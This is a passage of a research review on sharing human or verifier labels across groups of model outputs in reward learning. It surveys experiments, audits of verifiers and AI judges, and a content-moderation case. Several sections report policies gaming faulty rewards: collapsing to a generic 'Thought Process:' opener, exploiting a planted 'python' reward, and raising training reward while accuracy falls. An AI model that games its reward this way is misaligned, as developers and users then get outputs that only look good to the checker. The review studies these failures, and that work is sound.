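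Neither experiment closely resembles a misjudged cluster. Whole-group flips depend on the prompt, not the content of the outputs, so the policy has no feature to exploit. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, each problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps, and at a 10% flip rate the rewards were correct about 30 of those times. A person's mistaken label on refund promises, by contrast, is wrong every time training uses it.

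Errors from real judges can be much more harmful. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B reached a peak reward of 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even as the scores the judge gave it went up. The researchers ran each judge only once, and the two judges differ in the rate and pattern of their errors.

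### Wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key is a more lasting shared error because it affects every output to a question each time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose listed answers were mistakes the model itself had made.

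Earlier research had trained models on this dataset as an example of entirely wrong answers and found that the models still learned well. Zhu and Kang found that many of the "wrong" answers were right, because problems had several valid answers or software failed to match equivalent answers written differently. They removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

Training on those problems gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct answers, across three sets of mathematics tests. It did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. The loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

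The wrong answers were easy for the model to produce because they were its own. It earned 149% more reward on average when training with them than with correct answers, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. After training, the model did slightly better on a single try but solved fewer problems when given several tries. Training had made its usual answers more likely and the alternatives, which were sometimes right, less likely.

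J helps explain why these results differ so much from those of Lv and colleagues. If the answer key is always wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate is 1 and J can't be positive. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. When they used the model's own mistakes, accuracy on a single try didn't fall below the starting point, probably because the model still learned the expected answer format and some useful steps. J doesn't account for this learning because it treats each question separately.

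The most relevant experiment for human labels used errors people had made in a popular dataset for translating questions into SQL, a language for searching databases. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples and corrected 372. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples. In each incorrect example, one human mistake determined the rewards for every output, and it remained whenever training returned to the question. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharing one label across many outputs from the effect of the very high error rate of 62%.

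### When the model's majority answer labels the group

Some training methods use no answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers a question many times, and its most common answer becomes the label for the whole group. Only outputs that match this answer earn a reward. This group-level feedback comes from the policy instead of a person, so its source changes as the policy is trained.

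Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which rewards a model's outputs for matching their majority answer, works surprisingly well at first. Gupta and Joshi report that in one TTRL experiment, only 37% of the majority answers were right when training began, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 20, and a model gives eight wrong answers, 12 twice and six others once each. The label will be 12, so the two outputs that match it are wrongly rewarded. The other six correctly earn nothing, so 75% of the rewards are right.

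Those two answers of 12 each get an advantage of +1.73, so 12 becomes more common. If six of the eight outputs later give 12, only 25% of the rewards are right, even though the label hasn't changed. Once all eight give 12, every output gets the same reward, so GRPO's advantages are zero and nothing in the group can correct the policy's wrong answer.

Reward accuracy falls in practice. In one majority-vote run that the survey describes, it dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. In another study, the accuracy of the policy's outputs fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its training reward rose. The survey reports that methods of this kind eventually collapse by around 1,000 steps on large datasets, even in the most stable settings.

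Rewards based on majority votes can still help in shorter runs on small sets of questions, because reinforcing the majority answer makes a model more reliable if that answer is usually right. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 12.9 to 40.2. But average scores can hide losses. In a study of three models, accuracy on a single try stayed level or rose even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%.

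Majority voting's protection early in training depends on wrong answers being scattered. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, but the shop's chatbot can give only a few plausible ones. If most of its responses promise a refund, training on the majority vote will reward refund promises from the first step.

### From verifiers to reward models trained on group labels

The main lesson for cluster labels is that a policy can learn to exploit a wrong label on a recognizable kind of output. The features of a wrongly approved cluster work like the word "python", and measuring the reward model's accuracy before training may not reveal the danger. False positives should again be worse than false negatives.

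Egashira and colleagues' test of inconsistent errors also suggests that splitting similar outputs into several clusters could help. If people judge those clusters separately and make independent mistakes, the reward model will be trained on both right and wrong labels for that kind of output.

The cancellation in GRPO is less reliable with a reward model. A verifier can give eight outputs exactly the same reward, but a reward model nearly always gives them slightly different scores. If four responses score 5.00 and four score 5.02, GRPO turns the difference into advantages of −1 and +1, just as it would for rewards of 0 and 1. The policy may then learn to prefer longer responses or some other irrelevant feature from a group that should provide no signal. Because small score differences still produce advantages, a policy that has learned to trigger an error may not reach a plateau and can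 keep shifting toward outputs with even higher scores.

A misjudged comparison between clusters scores the wrong response above the right one, so even a policy that always offers store credit would gain by switching to refund promises. Right-or-wrong verifiers don't have this danger, since the faulty ones in Egashira and colleagues' false-positive tests gave some wrong answers the same reward as right ones, not a higher one.

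Two features of RLHF may limit the harm from wrong rewards. Reward models can average out independent labeling errors before reinforcement learning begins, while a verifier passes its random errors directly to the policy. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy should also make a complete collapse less likely. Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues set that penalty to zero in their main experiments.

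Error rates are hard to transfer to other settings. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimated that the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 22% of wrong answers and rejected 32% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi quote rates of 2% and 39%, respectively, for the same model, measured on data that included artificially corrupted answers. The first pair gives a J of 0.46 and the second 0.59, and neither pair measures which kinds of wrong answer the model accepts.

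## Trials in which people judged whole groups

Two research teams have trained simulated robots on people's judgments of whole groups. Both found signs that grouping saves human time. Neither measured the harm from shared errors, but one of their simulations suggests that a label from a group judgment can be less useful than a label from a separate judgment.

### Ranking clusters on a map of robot states

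In each round of CLRVis, a method from Zhang and colleagues, a program draws a map of 2,000 robot states and places similar ones close together. A person hovers over the points to see pictures of the states, draws loops around clusters whose members look about equally good, and ranks the clusters. The program then turns every pair of states from different clusters into a training comparison. The team also tried asking for a numerical score for each cluster, which people found difficult, and comparing only two clusters at a time, which worked less well than ranking several.

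In the three tasks, a robot arm had to reach a fixed dot, a swimming robot had to curl into a horseshoe, and a running robot had to stand on its head. Each task had a hidden formula for the true reward, which the researchers used to test the policies and to simulate judges. They ran each simulated setting five times. A real person supplied the rankings for three runs of the arm task and three of the swimming task, and the policies did about as well as they did with the simulated judge, or better. The running task would have taken too much human time to try with a real person.

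The researchers also simulated a judge who compared two states at a time, never made a mistake, and took three seconds per comparison. In the arm task, this judge needed 3,345 seconds to reach its best result, while CLRVis reached the same level in 1,330 seconds, about 2.5 times as fast. With the running robot, the times were 12,489 and 1,800 seconds, making CLRVis about seven times as fast. In the swimming task, both methods quickly came close to the best possible performance.

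The speedups are based on three seconds per comparison, a figure from earlier work with video clips. Still pictures may be quicker to compare. At two seconds per comparison, the speedups would be about 1.7 and 4.6.

Zhang and colleagues expected single comparisons to match or overtake cluster rankings once human time was plentiful, because single comparisons produce fewer wrong labels. They came close but stayed slightly behind. The researchers concluded that noise from using clusters did not significantly affect their overall results, but they did not isolate its effect, for example by training on the same clusters with every label corrected.

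Their simulated judge ranked clusters by their true average reward, so it never put a worse cluster above a better one. It also avoided clusters with unusually varied rewards, and all its wrong labels came from the impurity that remained in the clusters it labeled. The simulations therefore provide no evidence about misjudged clusters. The six runs with a real person may have included some, but the researchers did not count that person's mistakes.

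After the first round, the CLRVis map depends partly on the reward model, so states that the model treats as similar move closer together. This made clusters easier to label in later rounds, but it could also make an error self-reinforcing, as in some of the reinforcement learning experiments. If the reward model has wrongly learned that two kinds of state are equally good, the next map may put them side by side, and the person may give both the same label. The map also depends on what the states look like, which should limit the problem. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

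### Comparing groups of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues had people compare two groups of video clips instead of ranking clusters of still pictures. A program arranges the clips in a tree, with small groups of similar clips joining into larger ones, and displays the tree as a circular chart. Clicking a branch selects all its clips. The person can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group, and then chooses the group closer to the desired behavior.

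In ten test cases, the true reward varied less within the tree's groups than within clusters taken from the kind of flat map that CLRVis uses (p = 0.002). For continuous rewards, low variance within a group plays the same role as high purity does for good-or-bad labels.

The researchers then simulated three judges on six tasks, with five runs for each combination:

- The *pairwise judge* compared two clips at a time. An algorithm chose the clips on which three reward models disagreed most.
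- The *algorithm-led judge* compared groups of up to eight clips, also chosen by an algorithm.
- The *exploring judge* chose its own groups and spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behavior to the best. It used the true rewards to do this, as a stand-in for what a person might notice while looking around.

The table shows the average true reward of the final policies after 400 comparisons. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

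| Task | Pairwise judge | Algorithm-led judge | Exploring judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

The exploring judge did better than the pairwise judge on every task, though individual runs varied widely. After Kompatscher and colleagues put all the tasks on a common scale, the exploring judge's average was 69% higher than the pairwise judge's (p = 0.009). The algorithm-led judge's average was 41% higher, but that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

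The judges supplied different amounts of training data. Each group comparison yields several preferences (labeled training pairs). On average, the pairwise judge supplied 400 preferences, the exploring judge 690, and the algorithm-led judge 1,209.

### The same number of preferences

Kompatscher and colleagues repeated the simulation with the number of preferences held equal. This time the algorithm-led judge did worse than the pairwise judge, averaging −0.003 compared with 0.582 (p = 0.04) on the common scale, where the middle half of the runs falls between 0 and 1.

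Correlated labels would produce this result. In the first simulation, the algorithm-led judge supplied about three preferences per comparison. At that rate, 400 preferences would come from only about 130 comparisons, so their effective sample size would be below 400.

The exploring judge also compared groups, but it averaged 0.920, clearly better than the algorithm-led judge (p = 0.0008) and possibly better than the pairwise judge (p = 0.08). Grouping alone therefore can't explain the algorithm-led judge's poor result.

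The choice of groups probably mattered a great deal. The algorithm favored groups of similar size, with high variance between them and low variance within them, and many of these comparisons may have been too obvious to be informative. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. If it learns only that standing is better than lying on the ground, it will stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward against lying still. The exploring judge covered the whole range of behavior, but it did so with help from true rewards, which a real person would not have.

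Researchers could separate the two explanations by training on the same group comparisons twice, once with a single pair from each comparison and once with several. If the main problem is that the labels are correlated, the extra pairs should add little.

### All pairs or a sample of them

When Kompatscher and colleagues trained on every cross-group pair, as CLRVis does, their policies often got stuck. They therefore sampled only max(m, n) pairs from groups of m and n clips, enough for every clip to appear at least once. For two groups of eight, this means eight pairs instead of 64. They say fewer pairs keep the reward model from overfitting to a poor reward, but they give no figures for the comparison.

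In the earlier example of a score gap with a penalty, sampling eight of the 64 identical labels would produce a gap of 1.5 points between the groups, and the reward model would predict that the preferred group wins 81% of the time. Using all 64 would produce a gap of 3 points and a prediction of 95%. Sampling could help because it makes the reward model less confident in any single judgment, though it doesn't correct a wrong one.

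Using all pairs could also trap a policy even when every label is right. With all pairs, a comparison between two groups of eight counts 64 times as much as one between two single clips, compared with eight times as much under sampling. Early in training, most clips show a robot falling over, so the largest groups will often contain failures. Obvious lessons about falling could then outweigh finer ones about how to move.

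Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with policies getting stuck, but they suspected that the states on the map weren't varied enough. They let the robot follow its current policy for part of each episode and then act at random. With this change, they kept all the pairs and still got close to the best possible performance on all three tasks. Keeping all the pairs may therefore be safe when the data are varied enough, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

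The most cautious choice is to train on each judgment only once. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated a version of this by sorting robot and driving data into 10,000 clusters and training the reward model on one average member of each, labeled with the cluster's average reward. Of the six types of feedback tested across ten environments, this one and a version that compared two clusters generally produced the best policies. Training on cluster averages was also comparatively robust to noise added to the labels.

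That result is encouraging but doesn't show that grouping saves labor, because Metz and colleagues used as many clusters as labels of other types. The noise was also independent across clusters, so the reward model could average out many of the errors with 10,000 clusters but could not with 20.

### Ten experts and a hopping robot

Kompatscher and colleagues also tested their interface with ten people who had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year. Each person trained a one-legged robot twice, once by comparing pairs of clips and once by comparing groups of clips, in varying order. The instructions were to prefer clips in which the robot moved further right and to break ties by height. Each session had seven three-minute rounds of feedback, and the models were retrained after each round.

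The experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time when they compared groups instead of pairs. Measured against the true reward, 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the pair preferences. The researchers report no significance test for the difference in error rates.

The group sessions had a lower error rate than the pairwise sessions but produced more wrong labels, because they produced more labels overall. For every 100 preferences from the pairwise sessions, about 13 were wrong and 87 right. The group sessions produced about 187 preferences in the same time, of which about 20 were wrong and 167 right. The group sessions' errors probably also came in batches, since one mistaken group decision can mislabel several pairs.

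The policies trained on group comparisons earned an average true reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on pairs. They did better in seven of the ten cases and included the four best policies in the study. With only ten participants and large differences between runs, the gain was not statistically significant.

Most participants found the group interface more efficient but harder to use. A mistake in the pairwise interface produces only one wrong label, though one participant, who disliked how little that interface let people explore, imagined that mistakes in it "would be quite costly." Kompatscher and colleagues warn that people who work carelessly or "in very broad strokes" can add more noise when they judge groups.

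### When group judgments are more accurate

Kompatscher and colleagues argue that people make fewer mistakes when they compare two uniform groups of clips than when they compare two single clips. This could be because independent errors partly cancel in an average. In their simulations, a judge perceives each clip's reward with a random error and prefers the group with the higher average, so it is less likely to pick the wrong group than the wrong clip.

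The advantage depends on how uniform the groups are. Suppose the average rewards of two groups of eight clips differ by one point, and the judge's error for each clip has a standard deviation of one point. The table shows roughly how many training pairs would have the wrong label, assuming rewards and errors follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of true rewards within each group | Wrong labels if one judgment covers both groups | Wrong labels if the judge compares each pair separately |
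|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2% | 24% |
| 0.5 points | 10% | 25% |
| 1 point | 25% | 21% |

When all the clips in a group are equally good, judging the groups is far more accurate. When rewards vary as much within groups as average rewards differ between groups, judging the groups is slightly less accurate. The judge still nearly always picks the better group, but many clips in the worse group are better than the clips they are paired with.

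The simulated judge skipped any comparison in which the true rewards of the two groups overlapped significantly, which removed many boundary cases. The exploring judge skipped more comparisons than the algorithm-led judge because it often chose similar groups. The pairwise judge returned 400 preferences from 400 comparisons, so it apparently had to decide close cases too.

Real people can't see the true rewards and will sometimes judge groups that overlap. The experts could remove outliers, which probably helped. But they also chose about a third of their comparisons by exploring, so their error rate with groups may have been lower partly because the comparisons were easier.

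Averaging also fails when the judge makes the same mistake about every member of a group. In the first row of the table, if the judge's error were the same for all eight clips in a group, group judgments would also have a 24% error rate.

### Grading short answers in clusters

Teachers with large classes have a similar labeling problem, and clustering can reduce their work too. For *Powergrading* (2013), Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende collected 698 answers to each of ten questions from the US citizenship exam. Their program sorted the answers to each question into ten clusters and split each cluster into five subclusters. A grader could mark a whole cluster right or wrong, then reverse the mark on a subcluster or a single answer.

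In the 2013 study, three people graded every answer individually. The researchers then simulated a grader using these clusters, who always took the most useful next step according to one person's grades. No teacher used the clusters, so the results measure how well the clusters matched the grades but don't include mistakes a person might make when marking them.

After three steps, the simulated grader needed an average of 37 more steps to match every individual grade. Most answers were right, so a fair comparison is a grader who marks everything right and then corrects the mistakes one by one. After three corrections, that grader would still need about 104 more.

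The savings varied greatly by question. The question asking for the name of the first ten amendments to the US Constitution drew 57 distinct answers, and nine or ten steps remained. "What did the Declaration of Independence do?" drew 586 distinct answers, and between 87 and 154 steps remained, depending on whose grades the simulation used.

The wide range for the Declaration question is partly due to disagreement over which answers were correct. Two graders each accepted 587 of the answers, while the third accepted 492. Another question asked why the flag has 13 stripes, and some people answered "13 states" when the answer key said colonies. A teacher who marks a cluster of such answers applies one judgment, right or wrong, to all of them.

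The program divided clusters into subclusters, which made it easier to correct a minority of answers inside a cluster. In a version that used an answer key to mark some clusters automatically, splitting each cluster into five reduced the average number of remaining steps from 35.5 to 30.1. The program also reserved one cluster for answers that did not closely match any other group, which kept them from receiving a label meant for different answers.

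*Divide and correct* (Brooks, Basu and colleagues, 2014) reports that 25 teachers graded substantially faster with an interface that grouped similar answers than with a plain list, and gave students more feedback. Basu (2014) gives an example in which grading sped up from 6 answers per minute to 21, and 21 of the 25 teachers preferred the clusters. One teacher felt "less apt to mis-read or mis-grade any one answer" when similar answers appeared together. This is one teacher's impression rather than a measurement of accuracy, but seeing answers side by side could plausibly help a grader notice one that doesn't belong.

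Training a model on cluster grades is harder than grading the answers themselves. *Reducing Annotation Efforts in Supervised Short Answer Scoring* tested three ways to train an automatic grader using clusters, including one that used only selected pure clusters. All three worked mainly for very short answers and did not carry over well to answers of several sentences. Chatbot responses are often at least that long, so this result should worry people training reward models more than the success with citizenship questions should reassure them.

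Some human effort may be better spent forming the clusters than labeling them. In *Semi-Supervised Clustering for Short Answer Scoring*, people helped before and during clustering, for example by specifying pairs of answers that should or shouldn't be together. This raised kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, from 0.504 to 0.566. The improvement is useful, but many disagreements remain.

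### Trials with language-model outputs

In the closest trial with language models, people wrote rules for groups of outputs. For *Policy Maps*, Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2024) recruited 12 AI safety experts at Apple to explore a map of 400 emails and text messages with summaries written by a language model. The experts defined groups in words, such as "animal cruelty", and wrote rules (together called a "policy") that blocked a summary, added a warning, or removed certain content. A language model then assigned messages and summaries to each group.

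A rule like this is a form of group-level feedback. In a separate test, the system matched outputs to groups with 85.8% accuracy, so it would often apply even a perfect rule to the wrong outputs or fail to apply it to the right ones.

The experts also found exceptions inside groups that seemed to deserve a single label. One expert noticed that a person who receives a violent threat needs to know about it, and wrote a rule to show summaries of threats with a warning instead of blocking them as violent content. Of the 24 rules, three allowed content that a broader rule would normally block, and two blocked content that would normally be allowed. These exceptions are the same kind of problem as the refund promises in the mixed shop cluster, and people found them by looking at individual examples.

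Different experts would have defined the groups differently. They created 31 new groups covering 28 distinct ideas, and those who chose the same idea still defined it differently. One defined bullying by its intent to make a person feel bad, and another by its effect on the user's mental health. With one expert per group, such a choice would affect every label in the group, and no disagreement between experts would reveal it.

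Lam and colleagues did not train a reward model on the experts' decisions. Other projects that group language-model outputs don't always share labels within the groups. For example, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sorted responses to each of 50 open-ended questions into 15 clusters to get a varied selection, then collected ratings from several people for each response or pair of responses judged.

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces for human feedback. People compare whole groups in only two of them, CLRVis and one by Kompatscher and colleagues, both for simulated robots. In the three for language models, people compare or rank individual responses.

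Judging whole groups may save less time with text than with robot clips, because people can watch several clips side by side but have to read chatbot responses one after another. Reading only a few responses from each group would restore the time savings but could miss a minority of bad ones. Kompatscher and colleagues also recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that their chart would work for the much larger range of behavior in language models.

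## Measurements of shared errors in real data and systems

Most of the experiments so far used errors that researchers planted or simulated. Some studies have instead measured how often verifiers, AI judges and human labelers naturally make mistakes, and in what patterns. None of these studies looked at people labeling clusters of model outputs, so they are indirect evidence about group-level feedback.

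### Eight outputs, one verifier

A verifier judges each output separately, but its mistakes may be related because several outputs for one prompt often give the same answer in the same format. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this relationship on 24,998 mathematics problems. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote eight answers to each problem, and rule-based verifiers compared them with an answer key.

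The measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Let B be the variance of the groups' error rates multiplied by the group size k, and let W be the average variance within a group. Then

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

The ICC is 1 if, in each group, the verifier is wrong about all of the outputs or none of them. It is about 0 if errors are unrelated to group. Suppose a verifier is wrong about seven of the eight outputs for half of the prompts, and one of the eight for the other half. Over many prompts, B is 1.125 and W is 0.125, so the ICC is 1/2.

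Xin estimated an ICC of 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.56. The effective sample size formula then gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, so eight outputs provide as much information about the verifier's error rate as about 1.7 independent ones. The ICC for a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, was 0.66. That run covered only 6,500 groups and used a compressed version of the model, so it is weak evidence that stronger models produce more correlated errors.

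Shared prompt difficulty could account for much of the correlation. If a verifier's errors were independent within each prompt, with a 7/8 chance of error on each output for hard prompts and a 1/8 chance for easy ones, its ICC would be about 0.56, even though no error would make another more likely. Xin acknowledges this problem but does not separate the two explanations. The effect of difficulty can be large. Gupta and Joshi report that a different verifier, which had no answer key, wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

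It is also unclear what Xin counted as an error. Xin collected human labels for 5,556 outputs but computed the ICC from the verifiers' verdicts and the answer key. The paper doesn't explain how this method distinguishes a verifier's mistake from a correct rejection of a wrong answer. If the errors include correct rejections, the ICC of 0.53 largely measures how often the model fails repeatedly on the same problem.

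The correlation varied with the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with unit labels, 0.09 for trailing whitespace, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This may be because a stray space appears in only some outputs, while a verifier that can't parse square roots will reject every output that contains one.

Measuring the correlation takes many groups. Xin's estimate for answers that are large numbers was 0 with 29 groups and 0.66 with 243, so a developer with only 20 groups could not expect a reliable figure.

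### A few causes of many failures

An earlier audit, *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that don't change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end. A verifier that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers, including some on deliberately wrong answers. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two of them were configurations of the same software library, and they disagreed on about half of the rewrites.

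In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Half of the rewrites tested whitespace or punctuation, which inflates that share, but the verifier rejected 37% of those rewrites and only about 3% of the others. The gap was smaller in the other configuration, where the verifier rejected 50% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and about 38% of the rest. Whitespace and punctuation caused 74% of the failures there, but they also made up 68% of the tests.

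Another of the four verifiers accepted wrong answers in a completely predictable way. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more. Its average error rate on these tests, 16%, does not show this threshold.

The rewrites came from a program, so the audit can't show how often a model would write a stray period or what training on these verdicts would do. But policies have found and exploited errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe AI judges that approve a single symbol or a generic opening phrase in place of reasoning. The average rate of wrong approvals ranged from 6% for OpenAI's o1 to 81% for Llama-3-70B. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought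 Process:". Egashira and colleagues produced the same kind of collapse by planting a reward for the word "python".

### Nine judges who fail together

If developers ask several AI models to check a cluster's label, the models may all make the same mistake. Kohli's study used nine models from seven developers as judges, and their nine votes were worth only about two independent ones. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

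All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent judges.

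The average correlation between two judges' errors was only slightly lower for models from different developers (0.39) than for models from the same developer (0.44). The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation across the panel from 0.39 to 0.46.

Kohli tried to account for difficulty by sorting the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them. Using three levels of difficulty explained 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, and using ten levels explained 13.5%. Shared difficulty may explain more of the gap than this, because the pairs that are hard for people aren't always the ones that are hard for language models.

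The result also held on 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, which are closer to the judgments used in reward-model training. The nine judges again provided two effective votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. A panel can therefore be accurate even when its judges' votes do little to correct each other's errors.

People seemed to do better: simulated panels of ten were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three sets of sentences. This comparison probably overstates how well people did, because the same hundred people determined the correct answers, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct. The AI judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks involved choosing from a few options, so the numbers may differ for newer models or for grading long responses.

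### Estimated errors in preference datasets

Public preference datasets rarely include verified answers, so researchers estimate how many labels are wrong by comparing the labels with model predictions.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, took eight reward models that scored well on RewardBench and counted how many gave a higher score to the response the person had chosen in each HH-RLHF comparison. None of the eight models preferred the chosen response in 7.1% of comparisons, and only one to three did in another 18.7%. Together, these cases made up 39% of the comparisons about harmlessness and 21% of those about helpfulness.

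A label that the models disagree with is not always wrong. Three people reviewed 160 of the comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of agreement. The researchers then examined the cases where all eight models and most of the reviewers opposed the original label, and classed 64% of them as clear mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original annotator chose a response that suggested board games again. The remaining cases involved taste, different standards, or two bad responses. The 64% is a rough estimate because it comes from at most 40 comparisons. The reward models may also share errors, as Kohli's judges did, which would make their unanimous disagreement weaker evidence than eight independent opinions.

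*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives estimates for five datasets. It uses Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained model's predictions point strongly to a different one.

| Dataset | Labeled by | Items | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
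| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The paper treats the flagged labels as potentially wrong and reports no human check of them. The two highest figures seem too high to be error rates. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training comparisons, exactly half the number of items in the table, so the analysis probably treated each response as a separate item. A good response that lost to a better one could then look mislabeled. For SHP, a model that predicted at random would contradict about half of the labels, so the 47.8% may mostly reflect how poorly the model predicted them.

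The low figures, by contrast, could be underestimates. Like a filter based on loss, Cleanlab can miss a misjudged cluster because the model learns to predict the shared wrong label. Yeh and colleagues reduced this problem by using reward models they considered less likely to have learned the dataset's mistakes. But neither paper measured whether the wrong labels were on similar outputs.

### Human examples that guide millions of labels

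Some developers already use a small number of human judgments to label a much larger dataset. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million comparisons from public sources and selected 26 million of them to train reward models. About a million comparisons came from eight rounds of work that involved people. Each round had four main steps:

1. People verified the labels on some comparisons, using search engines to check facts and language models to run code.
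2. A reward model trained on AI-labeled comparisons, and the researchers tested it on the human-verified ones.
3. For each human-verified comparison, a program retrieved similar unverified ones. It retrieved eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong response, and fewer if the model had confidently chosen the right one. At 70% confidence, for example, it retrieved three.
4. Several language models labeled the retrieved comparisons. Their prompts included similar examples that people had verified.

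This method applies a human judgment less directly than copying it across a cluster, because the language models still label each retrieved comparison separately. A mistaken human example could lead the models to mislabel similar comparisons, but their labels might also differ from it. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often either happened.

The remaining tens of millions of comparisons went through automatic checks only. One check kept a comparison if its original label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-verified data, and also with either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. About 5 million comparisons passed this way without any new labeling. These checks can catch many careless labels, but they all depend on the human-verified data. One reward model was trained directly on the human-verified examples, the other was trained on AI labels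 guided by those examples, and the language models had the examples in their prompts. A mistake common in the human-verified data could therefore pass every check.

Human judgment improved quality the most. In a test on the first round, filtering new comparisons with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it 2.3 points above the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labeling without them.

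How carefully people labeled also mattered. Their labels raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidelines for each comparison and outside tools. This favors grouping, since the time it saves could be spent making each judgment more carefully.

The best model trained on the 26 million selected comparisons averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model. Adding discarded comparisons with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were therefore probably wrong, though Liu and colleagues had no budget to check them. High benchmark scores don't rule out shared errors on types of response the benchmarks rarely include.

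### One mistaken decision about a cartoon

In a well-documented case from social media, a single wrong judgment spread to many items, though these were people's posts rather than model outputs. Meta, which owns Facebook, keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and software can remove any post with a matching image. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) what happened when a reviewer added an image to one of these banks by mistake.

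The cartoon parodied the Colombian national police crest and showed officers beating a person on the ground. A Facebook user posted it in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. In January 2022, Meta's software removed the post because the cartoon was in an image bank meant for criminal organizations. It also removed identical posts. Meta later agreed that the cartoon broke none of its rules.

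Users appealed 215 of the removals, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. The posts contained the same image, so the cluster was almost perfectly pure and its one wrong label was wrong for every copy. The appeal reviewers judged each post separately and got only five wrong.

Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this type of bank. If the two made mistakes independently, each at the appeal reviewers' error rate, both would be wrong in about one in 1,850 cases. Either their shared mistake was a rare accident among many decisions, or the two reviewers' mistakes were related.

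The successful appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, so the shared error was detected. But when the Oversight Board took up the case a month later, nobody had acted on the alert and the cartoon was still in the bank.

Meta told the Board how many posts it had removed because of the mistake but did not let the Board publish the number. A single case also can't show how often the banks contain mistakes, and Meta declines to publish error rates for them in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. In the same response, Meta says that more teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review the group again. No users appeal mislabeled training examples, so developers would need to recheck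 some outputs individually to get a similar warning.

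## Tests of extra human checks

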